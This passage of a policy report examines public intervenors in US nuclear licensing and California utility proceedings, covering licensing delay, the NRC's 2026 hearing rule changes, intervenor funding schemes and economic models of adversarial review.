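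The intervenors did not get the licensing halt they wanted, and the cooling systems performed better in later experiments than they had feared. Tests with a small nuclear reactor in Idaho, beginning in December 1978, showed the core cooling better than the models had predicted. In 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations. But those test results did not exist in 1972, and the agency's own experts disagreed then about whether the systems would work.

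The AEC might have tightened the criteria without the coalition, since some of its own researchers already wanted it to. But the coalition got the researchers' doubts on the public record, where the commissioners had to deal with them. This would be harder today, because the NRC usually makes rules after inviting written comments, without a hearing at which critics can question witnesses. Even in license cases, under procedures adopted in 2004, the board asks most of the questions and a party generally needs permission to cross-examine.

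### Did intervention delay licenses or change plants?

In the 1970s supporters of nuclear power blamed intervenors for the long wait for construction permits. Average licensing time had risen from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to almost 38 months for those filed in 1970. Cohen tested this claim on 116 reactors whose owners applied between 1966 and 1974, counting identical units at one site only once. Cohen used the agency's published decisions to identify who had intervened at each plant, what they had argued and how each issue was resolved.

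Intervenors lost about three-quarters of the issues that Cohen counted. Boards ruled that none of the 32 issues about accidents, quality assurance, evacuation and security belonged in a licence case, mostly because they challenged general regulations. Intervenors' wins were often orders for more monitoring or tests, or small corrections to the environmental study.

Well-funded intervenors won a major concession on four issues, or 4 percent of those they raised, and other intervenors won none. Two of the four concerned cooling systems, and in both the intervenors forced utilities to install cooling towers. The third was the dispute over electricity demand at Nine Mile Point. The fourth was Calvert Cliffs, a Maryland plant whose opponents won a 1971 federal court ruling that required the AEC to conduct detailed environmental reviews of every plant. The count of four greatly understates what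 intervenors achieved, because it treats that industry-wide ruling as a single concession and leaves out the emergency cooling rulemaking.

Boards' rulings also don't record the changes that applicants made earlier. By 1978 the agency had requested and obtained changes to every construction application it had reviewed. Cohen suspected that the staff prepared more carefully when they expected opposition, which could have improved a design before any ruling. But the decisions don't show which changes the staff would have requested anyway.

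Cohen used a regression to estimate how the year of application and each kind of issue that intervenors raised affected delay, holding the other factors constant. The thesis and the article used slightly different samples and models, and their estimates differ a good deal.

| Issue raised by intervenors | Extra months, thesis | Extra months, article |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, including emergency cooling | 18.3 | 11.2 |
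| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 12.4 | 7.1 |
| Scope of the environmental review | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Safety in normal operation | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Technical environmental issues, such as cooling towers | −4.0 | −2.2 |
| Procedure, such as claims of bias | −1.0 | −3.7 |

The estimates in the last three rows are too close to zero, given their uncertainty, to show any effect. Almost every well-funded intervenor raised procedural complaints, so if legal maneuvering were the main cause of delay, cases with those complaints should have been much longer. Cohen concluded that cases ran long when the agency was unsure about an important safety question. His conclusion fits the accident issues especially well, since boards ruled them all out of order but the cases still took longer.

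The figures don't prove that raising an accident issue caused the delay. Intervenors may have chosen to raise such issues at plants that already worried the staff, and a long case gave them more time to think of objections. Intervenors also tended to raise several issues at once, which makes the effect of each issue hard to estimate from roughly 90 cases. Cohen warned that the article's regression could identify general trends, but that its estimates of the size of each effect might have no predictive value.

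In a simpler calculation in the thesis, cases with a well-funded intervenor took about a year longer than others, after allowing for the year of application. Some contested cases were still faster than uncontested ones. Among the 1972 applications, opponents contested Beaver Valley 2 in Pennsylvania, which got its permit in 18 months, while the uncontested Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi took 22. Forked River in New Jersey, also uncontested, took 37 months, including 26 to assemble its licensing board.

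Cohen estimates in the thesis that the delay from an accident issue added about 16 percent to the cost of a plant. The estimate is uncertain because only about a third of the plants were finished, and Cohen had to use the utilities' forecasts for the rest. If it is roughly right, the delay was worthwhile only if the extra scrutiny prevented serious harm. Cohen thought the scrutiny led to some additional caution but did not try to estimate what that caution was worth.

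Intervenors did not always argue for more caution. In 1974 the AEC's staff and the ACRS wanted the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant to fill its containment with nitrogen, so that hydrogen could not explode in an accident. The company and the intervenors both opposed the idea.

There seems to be no equally detailed study of modern cases. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026) summarizes the NRC's published planning estimates. The agency expects hearing requests in about 15 proceedings a year. It expects boards to grant requests in about 60 percent of those, and about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. A board grants a request if it admits a single contention, so the share of contentions that boards admit is probably lower than 60 percent. The estimates do not include how often intervenors win.

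### Faster hearings in 2026

The NRC changed two kinds of hearing in 2026. One is the mandatory hearing, which federal law requires for certain licences, including those for new reactors, even if nobody objects. The commissioners traditionally held these hearings near the end of the process, when they could question the staff about a nearly complete review. In June the agency moved them to the beginning, for both new and pending applications. NRC (2026) described the aim as "public engagement and information exchange", and Nieh, the chairman, said earlier hearings would give the public more insight into licensing decisions.

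The NRC had already removed its requirements for specific environmental findings at mandatory hearings, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). An early hearing lets people raise concerns while the staff can still act on them, but the commissioners can no longer use it to examine the staff's conclusions, because the staff have not reached any. In an uncontested case, that removes a public test of the staff review.

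The changes to contested hearings matter more to intervenors. In March the NRC proposed to finish most of these cases within 8 to 14 months and to have the parties submit more of their evidence at the start. On October 30 it adopted a revised rule that sorts cases into three tracks. The rule took effect on December 3, 2026, for proceedings announced from that date.

| Track | Typical application | Time to request a hearing | Target for completing the hearing |
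|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor without an approved design | 60 days | 262 days after the notice |
| Focused | Most license renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Certain small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

In a standard case, the board has 135 of the 262 days to hold the hearing and decide the admitted contentions. The targets assume the hearing starts as soon as the board admits a contention. Allowing for complications, the NRC expects most proceedings to take 11 to 13.5 months from start to finish.

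The NRC mainly argues that the old process wasted time. Hearings generally waited until the staff had finished their review, and the hearing stage alone then took an average of well over nine months. The executive order that narrowed the ACRS's role also requires the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and license renewals within a year. Starting hearings earlier lets the board and the staff work at the same time. The NRC estimates that annual spending on contested cases by all sides will fall from $59.9 million to $46.5 million. Gayed notes that the rule does not make the tests for standing and contentions harder to meet, and Nieh maintains that it "preserves public participation" (Newsroom America).

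The agency also dropped two proposals that would have made challenges harder for petitioners. The first would have required more evidence at the start. According to the law firm Pillsbury, applicants would have submitted affidavits and other evidence on the merits before the board had admitted a contention, and petitioners would have had to respond with their own evidence or leave the applicants' unanswered. The second would have split the decisions on standing and contentions, so a group could have paid experts to prepare its contentions and learned a week after filing them that it had no standing.

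Even so, early deadlines are hardest on groups with little money. An applicant decides when to file and can spend years preparing with help from the engineers who designed the plant. Its opponents have 30 to 60 days to read the application, find a lawyer and recruit experts. Poor groups can't hire more people to meet the deadline, so they depend on volunteers, who mainly need time. Morgan Lewis expects the shorter deadlines to require "increased effort earlier in the proceeding". A shorter hearing may save a group money later, but only if it can first afford to get a contention admitted.

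Starting the hearing early also deprives intervenors of information. Under the old schedule, they could usually read the staff's completed evaluation before the hearing and use any doubts it contained. Now they may have to argue without it, and the final rule ends the staff's duty to compile a file of documents for the hearing. If the evaluation later reveals a problem, intervenors can file a new contention, but they must show that the information is new and materially different. The March proposal would have set an even stricter test for contentions filed after the hearing's target date. The groups in the emergency cooling hearings relied heavily on documents and witnesses from inside the government, which an outside expert could not have replaced.

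The NRC had also proposed requiring groups to appear through a lawyer, citing cases in which people without legal training had misunderstood the procedures and filed arguments that the board could not consider. The Catawba case shows that the problem is real, but a group that could not afford a lawyer would have had to stay out or rely on a member to intervene as an individual. Gayed reports that the final rule keeps the right of non-lawyers to represent themselves. Individuals would have kept that right under the proposal too, so it is unclear whether a residents' group can still send a member to argue its case.

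## Who pays the intervenors, and what does the money buy?

Intervenors in US reactor cases pay for their own lawyers and experts. In 1976 Congress's chief auditor told the NRC that it could legally help with these costs, but the agency chose not to, and in 1980 Congress prohibited it from doing so. In California, by contrast, the utility regulator makes utilities pay the groups that challenge them if it finds afterwards that the groups' work was useful.

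### The NRC decides not to pay

The AEC, the NRC's predecessor, tentatively concluded in 1974 that it could fund intervenors. Two court rulings in 1975 cast doubt on that, so the NRC asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, whether it could pay them. GAO's *Authority To Provide Financial Assistance to Participants in Regulatory Agency Proceedings* (1976) concluded that the agency could pay an intervenor who could not afford to take part, if it judged that person's participation necessary. Congress had told the NRC to admit affected people to its hearings and had given it money for "necessary expenses". By a long-standing rule, an agency with money for a purpose may spend it on whatever that purpose reasonably requires.

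The opinion stated the test in two ways, requiring in one passage that the intervenor's participation be "essential" to deciding the matter and in another only that the NRC find it necessary for representing opposing views adequately. The NRC chose the stricter version and announced in November 1976 that it could not imagine a case that would meet that test, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977). Three weeks later, in an opinion for the FDA, the Comptroller General dropped the stricter version and said an agency could pay if it reasonably expected the intervenor to "contribute substantially to a full and fair determination" of the issues.

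The NRC also had policy reasons for not paying intervenors. It doubted that paid intervenors would contribute much more than unpaid ones did, because it considered reactor safety well understood and its staff diligent. It expected delays and a bill of perhaps several million dollars. It accepted that outsiders had more to offer when it was writing general rules. But the national groups that took part in rulemaking had other donors, so the NRC concluded that those asking for federal money simply preferred to spend their own on something else. The commissioners also thought that unelected officials should not decide whether to fund intervenors without guidance from Congress.

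As an exception, they asked Congress for $200,000 to help poor participants in a proceeding on the wide use of plutonium in reactor fuel, because the issues were new and the decision would have far-reaching effects. This weakens their general argument, since the same could be true of an application for a new type of reactor.

Commissioner Victor Gilinsky dissented. He wanted the NRC to pay intervenors in the few cases that met the strict test and to ask Congress for permission to pay in others. In his experience, intervenors had often pushed the agency into necessary action. By attacking the staff's public position, intervenors had also shown him and his colleagues sides of an issue that the commissioners would otherwise have missed. The majority's confidence in reactor safety soon looked misplaced, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Nobody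 can know whether a funded intervenor would have spotted the danger first.

### From a power line in New York to a ban in Congress

Opponents of a power line in Greene County, New York, tested the Comptroller General's view in court. They had fought the line for six years before the Federal Power Commission and wanted the commission to reimburse their legal costs. The commission refused, partly because the opponents were "protecting their own interests". In June 1977 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal by five votes to three. Van Graafeiland (1977), in *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission*, wrote for four of the judges that an agency may spend public money only as Congress authorizes, and that courts make the final decision on what Congress has authorized.

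Chief Judge Kaufman cast the fifth vote, but agreed with the three dissenters that agencies could no longer work at their best without public funding for intervenors. He expected funding to reduce appeals and the number of cases that courts sent back to agencies. He was concerned about who would choose the recipients, since every intervenor can sincerely claim to speak for the public, and he thought elected representatives should set the terms. The dissenters replied that when intervenors help an agency do its job, their costs are part of the cost of running the agency. Half of the judges who heard the case favored public funding and disagreed only about whether it needed a new law.

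Several other agencies went ahead with funding anyway. Environmental Law Reporter's *NOAA Finds Implicit Authority to Assist Intervenors* (August 1977) listed the NRC as the only agency that had formally refused to start a program after considering the Comptroller General's opinions. The Federal Trade Commission, which had explicit permission from Congress, ran the largest program. *Funding Public Participation in Department of Energy Proceedings* (Boasberg and Feldesman, 1978) reports that the commission granted over $1.2 million to 38 organizations in three years, an average of about $32,000 each. The highway safety agency committed about $80,000 to 21 applicants.

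By 1980 the NRC was planning its own pilot program to pay intervenors. A House committee had stated in a report that the agency's budget included nothing for them, so the NRC asked GAO whether it could still pay them. GAO's *Financial Assistance to Intervenors in Proceedings of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) concluded that it could, because a committee's wishes do not bind an agency unless Congress writes them into law. But the Comptroller General warned that agencies ignore such wishes "at the peril of strained relations with the Congress".

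That July the NRC announced a more modest plan to give intervenors free hearing transcripts, which could cost $1,000 a day, and to copy and deliver some of their documents. It would also ask every party for two copies of each filing instead of 20. Congress then barred the agency from using its fiscal 1981 budget to "pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate" intervenors. In December, GAO (1980) ruled that only the cut in copies could go ahead, because it removed an expense for all parties instead of moving the intervenors' expenses to the agency.

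The ban still allowed some free transcripts. The NRC then proposed giving them to every party, including the applicant, to make hearings more efficient. GAO's *Propriety of Procedural Cost Reduction Program for Intervenors Instituted by NRC* approved this on the grounds that any benefit to intervenors would be incidental.

The 1980 ban covered only one year's funding. Congress renewed it and in 1992 worded it to cover later budgets, so it still appears to bind the NRC.

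Congress had taken the opposite approach with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which succeeded the Federal Power Commission, the agency in the Greene County case. Under 16 U.S.C. 825q-1, FERC may pay the costs of an intervenor who "substantially contributed to the approval" of the intervenor's position. The proceeding must be significant, and taking part without payment must cause the intervenor significant financial hardship. The law authorized up to $7.1 million for 1978 to 1981, but it does not require FERC to pay, and FERC must write rules before it can. FERC did not open the public participation office described in the same law until 2021, and by then it had still not written the rules. Its budget now comes from the same annual act as the NRC's, so the ban may cover FERC too.

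### How California pays

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets the rates of the state's private utilities and reviews how they manage safety risks. A group that wants payment for challenging a utility there goes through six steps:

1. It files a notice of intent to claim compensation, normally within 30 days of the first procedural conference.
2. It shows that it represents customers and that taking part without payment would cause it "significant financial hardship".
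3. It takes part in the case at its own expense until the commission decides.
4. Within 60 days of the decision, it files a claim that lists each person's hours by issue and cites the passages that reflect its arguments.
5. The commission decides whether the group made a substantial contribution, how many of the hours were reasonable, and what rate to pay for them.
6. The utility pays within 30 days, with interest that starts 75 days after the group filed its claim. The money ultimately comes from the utility's customers.

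A group that is not poor can still show hardship if each member's financial stake in the case is small compared with the cost of taking part, which is true of almost any group of household customers. The commission can ask for the group's accounts and a list of its donors. Once the commission has found hardship, it normally presumes hardship for that group in cases that begin within a year of the finding.

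The test of substantial contribution is harder to pass. By law, the group must have "substantially assisted the commission in the making of its order or decision", and the commission must have adopted, at least in part, one of the group's factual or legal arguments or recommendations. The commission itself judges whether a group has passed, and it has sometimes been generous. It has paid groups even after rejecting their proposals, because their analysis helped it understand the consequences of its choice. But it also refuses to pay for hours that it finds excessive or duplicative.

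The rates are meant to match the market. In 2024 the most experienced lawyers could earn about $561 to $774 an hour, and experts in one senior category $253 to $391. The commission pays half the normal rate for travel and for preparing the claim. A group can claim no more for an outside consultant than it agreed to pay, but it can claim the market rate for its own employees. A group that pays its employees less than the market rate can therefore lose part of a claim and still cover its costs.

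### Two awards to one group

The Protect Our Communities Foundation, a San Diego nonprofit, opposes power lines it considers unnecessary and promotes local solar power. In June 2026 it received $169,290 of the $182,820.75 it had claimed for one case, or 93 percent. Five weeks later it received $29,070.70 of the $126,160 it had claimed for another, or 23 percent.

The first case concerned permits for power lines. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Protect Our Communities Foundation* (2026) describes how several of the group's arguments influenced the final rules. A sentence in a draft treated a power line as "existing" once the commission had authorized it, even if nobody had built it, so changes to unbuilt lines would have gone through a simpler permit process. The commission deleted the sentence after the group objected. The commission also agreed with the group and others that it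 should not rush through a settlement proposed by the utilities. It credited the group with contributing to a ruling that denied the group's own request for a rehearing, because that ruling clarified what the new rule meant.

The cuts were small. The commission lowered the rate for work that one lawyer had done before qualifying, and struck 13.5 hours of work on environmental exemptions that had not affected the outcome. It also refused to pay for seven hours of work by a former president of the commission, whom the group had hired as a consultant, because two of the group's lawyers had worked on the same filing.

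The second case concerned how much spare generating capacity electricity suppliers must secure beyond the expected peak in demand. The margin was 17 percent, and the commission's staff had proposed 23.5 and 26.5 percent based on a computer study. The group wanted to keep the margin at 17 percent, arguing that the study assumed too little imported power and so underestimated California's electricity supply. The commission postponed the decision and eventually chose 18 percent.

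CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to the Protect Our Communities Foundation* (2026) gives the group little of the credit for that seemingly favorable result. Many other parties had opposed the increase. The commission found that the group's comments on imports "were confusing and/or reflected misunderstandings" of the study. On home solar panels and batteries, the group had largely repeated two other groups' proposal, which the commission did not adopt. The group had also taken its objections about local power needs to the commission without first raising them with the grid operator that wrote the report. The commission struck every hour on these last two subjects and 70 percent of the hours on two others. In all, it disallowed 249 of the 326 hours the group claimed for work on the case.

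The awards differ mainly because the commission could trace particular changes to the group's arguments in the first case, but in the second it saw the group as one of many making the same point. The commission reasonably objects to making customers pay a dozen groups for the same comment. But the group said it was the first to question the import assumption and that others took up the argument later. The commission marked this claim "noted" and did not answer it. If the claim is true, the test penalized the group for persuading others. The commission also had a reason to undervalue the work, because the group was criticizing a study by the commission's own staff.

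### A physicist and a wildfire model

Since 2007, the Mussey Grade Road Alliance has intervened in cases about fires started by power lines. In one case, it was paid to contest Southern California Edison's safety evidence in detail. Edison wanted to bury hundreds of miles of power lines to keep them from starting fires. The alliance's only expert, the physicist Joseph Mitchell, examined the models Edison used to decide where fires were most dangerous and what to do about them.

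One objection concerned strong wind, which makes a fire more likely to start, because it breaks branches and brings down lines, and also makes the fire spread faster. An invented example shows why a model must connect the two effects. Suppose a line has ten windy days and 355 calm days a year. It starts a fire on one windy day in 100 and on one calm day in 10,000, and a fire destroys 100 homes on a windy day but only one on a calm day. Its fires will destroy about ten homes a year on average. If a model instead averages the chance of a fire and the damage separately over all days, then multiplies the two averages, it predicts about half a home a year, one-twentieth of the true figure.

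Mitchell also found that Edison's safety measures were distorting its data. Utilities cut off power in dangerous winds, and a line without power cannot start a fire. The windiest places may therefore have few recorded fires, and a model trained on past fires will underestimate their risk. One remedy is to count damage that crews find after a shutoff, such as a branch across a wire, as a sign that a fire could have started.

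His third objection was to the framework Edison used to choose which lines to bury. It sorted places by how bad a fire would be, using criteria such as the lack of escape routes, but did not account for how likely a fire was to start there. It also did not account for whether a cheaper measure would be enough, such as covered conductor, which is overhead wire wrapped in insulation.

In a November 2022 report, the commission's safety staff agreed with Mitchell about the wind and the shutoffs and recommended that Edison use the damage data. In its September 2025 ruling on Edison's plan, the commission found that the company had largely failed to show why it needed its framework. It limited burial to the highest-risk lines, and most of the rest would get covered conductor. It accepted that burial might still make sense in very windy places, as the alliance had argued. According to the alliance,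 the plan shrank from 685 miles of buried line to 212. The commission found too little evidence for the alliance's argument that higher electricity rates shorten poor people's lives. When the alliance filed its claim, it still considered Edison's treatment of wind inadequate.

The final plan followed a proposal from a larger consumer group, The Utility Reform Network (TURN). Edison had argued that TURN's results depended on how it ranked the lines by risk. Mitchell tested a similar mix of buried and covered lines but chose the lines at random, and still found that Edison's plan cost too much for the risk it removed. This independent check is probably the alliance's most useful contribution to the final decision, though its dollar value is hard to estimate.

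CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Mussey Grade Road Alliance* (2026) awarded the alliance $147,592.92 of the $154,013 it had claimed. It cut a first-class air fare of more than $1,100 to $350. The alliance estimated that the smaller plan would save customers about $800 million, and argued that even a small share of the credit would justify its fee. That is plausible, but it relies on the alliance's own estimate. The savings will also be worth less if covered wires start fires that burying them would have prevented.

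### Experts on a nuclear plant

California's scheme has also paid for experts in a nuclear case. In 2023 the CPUC considered whether Diablo Canyon, the state's last working nuclear plant, should run past its planned closing date. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, presented seven expert witnesses and questioned the utility's witnesses about earthquake studies and the condition of a reactor vessel. The commission conditionally approved the extension, rejecting the group's argument that it would be imprudent. At the group's urging, however, it stated explicitly which side had to prove what.

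San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace claimed $481,535.11. An administrative law judge's proposed decision, Atamturk's *Decision Granting Compensation to San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* (2026), recommended $179,345.45, which the commissioners could accept or change. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility* (2025) approved $319,085.71 of the $662,294.49 claimed by the Alliance, another opponent in the same case.

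The CPUC was deciding whether the extension was affordable and prudent, while the NRC is responsible for radiation safety. California's utility customers can therefore pay for an expert to discuss a reactor vessel in a case about costs, although the NRC cannot pay that expert in its own safety proceedings.

### The risk and the wait

A group that intervenes in California does not know how much money it will get back, or when. In July 2025, Atamturk proposed paying nothing on a claim of $103,776.45 (*Decision Denying Intervenor Compensation Claim of Community Legal Services*, 2025). The Green Power Institute filed a claim in January 2024 and waited until September 2026 for half of it (CPUC, *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute*, 2026).

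| Intervenor | Subject | Claimed | Awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mussey Grade Road Alliance | Edison's wildfire models | $154,013 | $147,593 | 96% |
| Protect Our Communities Foundation | Power-line permits | $182,821 | $169,290 | 93% |
| Green Power Institute | Four commission resolutions | $212,935 | $105,600 | 50% |
| Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility | Diablo Canyon extension | $662,294 | $319,086 | 48% |
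| San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace | Diablo Canyon extension | $481,535 | $179,345 (proposed) | 37% |
| Protect Our Communities Foundation | Spare generating capacity | $126,160 | $29,071 | 23% |
| Community Legal Services | Diablo Canyon staff retention | $103,776 | $0 (proposed) | 0% |

These seven claims are not a representative sample, but they show how widely the outcome can vary, even for one group in one summer.

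On August 24, 2026, the commission had 137 unpaid claims totaling about $20.6 million, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026). Forty-one had waited more than a year, including 11 that had waited more than two, and the oldest dated from January 2023. Intervenors cause some of the delays. Mothers for Peace, for instance, took until November 2025 to supply financial information that the commission had requested in 2023. Eight of the 11 oldest claims belonged to the Green Power Institute, which suggests a problem with that group's claims as well as a general backlog. But even the Mussey Grade alliance, which the commission clearly values, has faced a long wait. An earlier edition of CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) shows that in January another of its claims, for $171,393, was almost a year old.

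The interest makes up for some of the delay, but in the meantime a group needs savings, patient donors, or experts who will wait for their money. That favors organizations that bring many cases, because they can use one award to finance the next case and can absorb an occasional bad result. The August list has only 23 claimants, one of them an individual. TURN accounts for about 40 percent of the money claimed, including one claim for $2.8 million.

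### What the evidence shows about results

The California decisions are the best evidence on what the money buys, because they connect payments to particular arguments and hours. They show that the money pays for things volunteers could rarely provide, such as months of work by a physicist or the cross-examination of a utility's engineers. But they are weak evidence that intervenors changed the outcome. Claimants write the accounts of their own influence, and when the commission marks an entry "verified", it often confirms only that its decision contains the passage the claimant quoted. No party opposed the Mussey Grade claim or either of the Protect Our Communities claims.

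Cohen's study of reactor licensing supports the same conclusion. It found that only well-funded intervenors won major concessions, but donors may have given more to the groups with the strongest cases. A better test would compare similar cases with and without paid intervenors to see whether the regulator asked for more changes and whether those changes held up later.

California's experience bears on two of the NRC's predictions from 1976. The agency feared that funding intervenors would cost several million dollars. California's unpaid claims alone now come to several times that, though inflation accounts for part of the difference. The NRC also doubted that funded intervenors would add much to the work of a diligent staff, but in the Edison case a paid intervenor found flaws in a company's safety model, and the regulator's staff agreed with him.

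### Payment in advance

A regulator can instead choose whom to fund before the hearing. The Comptroller General's 1976 test suited this approach because it depended on whether an intervenor could be expected to contribute. The NRC planned to use the test for the plutonium proceeding and invited applications before Congress had approved the money.

Ontario passed its Intervenor Funding Project Act in 1988 and let it lapse in 1996. The act applied to hearings on energy and the environment. Before a hearing began, a separate funding panel decided which groups would get money and how much, and the company or agency proposing the project had to pay. Groups seeking funding had to show that they represented a distinct public interest, lacked the money to do so properly, had tried to raise money elsewhere and had a clear plan for spending what they were given.

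The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, can fund the kind of expert help that the NRC cannot. Since 2011, its Participant Funding Program has helped members of the public and Indigenous groups pay for reviewing documents, hiring experts and attending hearings. A committee from outside the commission reviews their applications and recommends awards, and the nuclear industry bears the cost through its license fees.

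Boasberg and Feldesman's 1978 report, written for a group of energy advocates, recommended a similar arrangement for the US Department of Energy. An independent office with eight to ten staff would distribute $5 million to $7.5 million, at $100,000 to $150,000 per proceeding. The office would be separate from the officials whose decisions the funded groups would contest. California's scheme lacks that separation because the commission decides how much its critics' work was worth.

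Payment in advance lets in groups that could never finance a case themselves and wait two years to be repaid. But the funder has to choose groups before seeing their work. It may pay for poor work, or for five groups that turn out to have the same argument, and it can no longer withhold money from those who waste it. It may also favor familiar or agreeable groups, which is a version of Kaufman's worry about who should choose. California's scheme avoids most of these mistakes by judging the work before paying for it. But it excludes people who can't risk going unpaid, who may include the plant neighbors with the most to lose.

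Paying afterwards has another drawback in safety disputes. If an expert spends a month checking a company's calculation and finds it sound, the regulator has no objection to adopt, so the expert has little to claim for, even though the check was useful because nobody knew the answer beforehand. An expert who needs a finding to get paid also has a reason to exaggerate a doubtful one. Tying payment to what the regulator adopts also discourages groups from raising a serious concern that the regulator seems determined to reject.

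The two methods can be combined. A funding panel that does not decide the case could pay a fixed sum in advance for an expert to review the evidence and publish the results, whatever they are. The group could later claim payment for testimony and legal work that proved useful. It would still carry some financial risk, but it could afford to find out whether it had a case.

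## When should contested review lead to better decisions?

Paying for an intervenor's experts may not improve the regulator's decisions, and the record alone can't show whether it does. Economists have modeled the conditions under which rival parties inform a decision-maker well. Three of these models are especially relevant, and all three assume that the decision-maker wants to get the answer right.

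### What a regulator can learn from silence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider parties who know the facts and have a stake in the decision. The parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and the decision-maker can verify whatever they show.

Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 to 5, and the regulator knows that the company has the result. A company with a 5 will publish it. If the regulator sees no score, it can rule out a 5, so a company with a 4 should publish too, so that the regulator doesn't assume its score is lower. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until only a company with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. A skeptical regulator can therefore treat a missing score as a 1 without needing an opponent to point this out.

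A naive decision-maker learns only what somebody shows it. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that such a decision-maker benefits from hearing parties with conflicting interests, because one may reveal what another hides. This works fully only if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known and can prove it.

People are less skeptical than the theory requires. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) ran a laboratory game in which senders drew a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number, and senders earned more for higher guesses. With one sender, only 25 percent of those who drew a 2 revealed it, compared with 71 percent of those who drew a 3. When two senders competed for the receiver's preference, the figures rose to 41 and 85 percent. Receivers did not get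 better at interpreting silence, but they earned more because senders stayed silent less often. However, each sender could reveal only their own number, whereas an intervenor tries to expose what the applicant has left out.

That difference matters because rivalry can also reduce disclosure. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) imagine two companies whose drugs each work well for 20 percent of patients. Half of the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only a drug that probably works for them. If both companies reveal which patients benefit, each sells to 34 percent of patients. If neither does, each sells to 25 percent. But if only one does, it sells to 20 percent and its rival sells to 40 percent, so both stay silent. If each could also test the other's drug, it would gain by revealing which patients the rival's drug doesn't help,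 and patients could learn which drugs work for them.

Under Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition, each party can produce as much information alone as all the parties could together. Competition then cannot leave the decision-maker with less information than the parties would have provided by agreement. Few challengers come close to meeting this condition. A residents' group, for example, cannot run its own clinical trial or test a reactor's emergency valves.

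### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, start from the fact that finding evidence takes time and money. They assume that an employer cannot easily write a contract that pays for good evidence, so the employer pays according to the decision that follows. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, sets out the simplest version of this argument.

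Suppose a regulator can tighten a rule, relax it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence on either side costs K and succeeds with probability x. The regulator changes the rule if there is evidence on only one side, and leaves it alone if there is evidence on both sides or neither.

If x, the chance that a search succeeds, is 0.6, an investigator who earns a bonus when the rule changes has a 60 percent chance of earning it by searching only one side. If the investigator searches both sides, the rule changes only when exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent. The second search therefore costs money and makes the bonus less likely. Whenever x is above one-half, no payment based on the decision will persuade one person to search both sides.

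Two advocates don't have this problem. Each gets paid only if the rule moves their way, which happens when their own search succeeds and their opponent's fails. The probability of that is x(1 − x), so a payment of K/[x(1 − x)] just covers the cost of searching. With K at $24,000 and x at 0.6, the payment is $100,000, and each advocate wins it 24 percent of the time. When x is below one-half, a large enough bonus will get one investigator to search both sides, but the expected bill is higher. At x = 0.25, it is 3K, compared with 2K for two advocates.

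This advantage disappears if the employer can pay for evidence directly, because it could then offer one investigator K/x for each piece. Using advocates also has a drawback, because an advocate who happens to find evidence for the other side will hide it. The rule may then stay unchanged because one advocate hid evidence and the other found none.

Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time, one may give up after the other finds something, unless the employer also pays for a draw. If the advocates search in turn, the employer can save money by setting the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first found, but the process either takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

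### Opposing parties or a neutral investigator?

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares hearing two opposing parties with having a neutral arbitrator investigate alone. Hearing the parties produces better decisions, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses if neither proves anything.

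In an invented example, a valve has an even chance of being sound. The applicant has a 90 percent chance of knowing whether it is, the challenger has a 10 percent chance, and a neutral investigator has a 50 percent chance, the average of the two. An investigator who doesn't know has to guess, so 25 percent of the decisions are wrong. If the regulator instead hears the parties and rejects the valve unless the applicant proves it sound, it rejects every unsound valve. Its only mistakes are rejecting sound valves when the applicant doesn't know they are sound, which happens in 10 percent of the sound half, or 5 percent of all cases.

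In this simple case, the error rate with opposing parties is (1 − a)/2, where a is the better-informed party's chance of knowing the truth. With the investigator, it is (1 − m)/2, where m is the average of the two parties' chances. Having opposing parties therefore leads to fewer errors whenever one party knows more than the other, provided the regulator puts the burden of proof on the better-informed party. Drug and reactor regulators already put the burden on the applicant.

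The challenger in this example never changes a decision, because the burden of proof alone determines it. A challenger has more to contribute when the applicant can mislead the regulator, but then Shin's result no longer holds reliably. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2021) lets both parties misreport what they know, with larger penalties for larger lies. The decision-maker then sometimes chooses wrongly, and a neutral investigator does better if the investigator is likely enough to get accurate evidence. Shin had warned that his result might depend on evidence being verifiable. This is a realistic worry, since the Ketek trial included fraudulent patient data.

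Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also find that neither regime is better in general. The parties have better information than the paper's ideal neutral investigator, but each presents only its most favorable evidence, while the investigator uses the average of the whole sample.

### When is a review worth its price?

A regulator cannot set a budget for contested review from these models alone. It also needs to know how many flaws its staff miss, how many of those an outsider would catch, and what the review costs. All the figures in the following example are invented.

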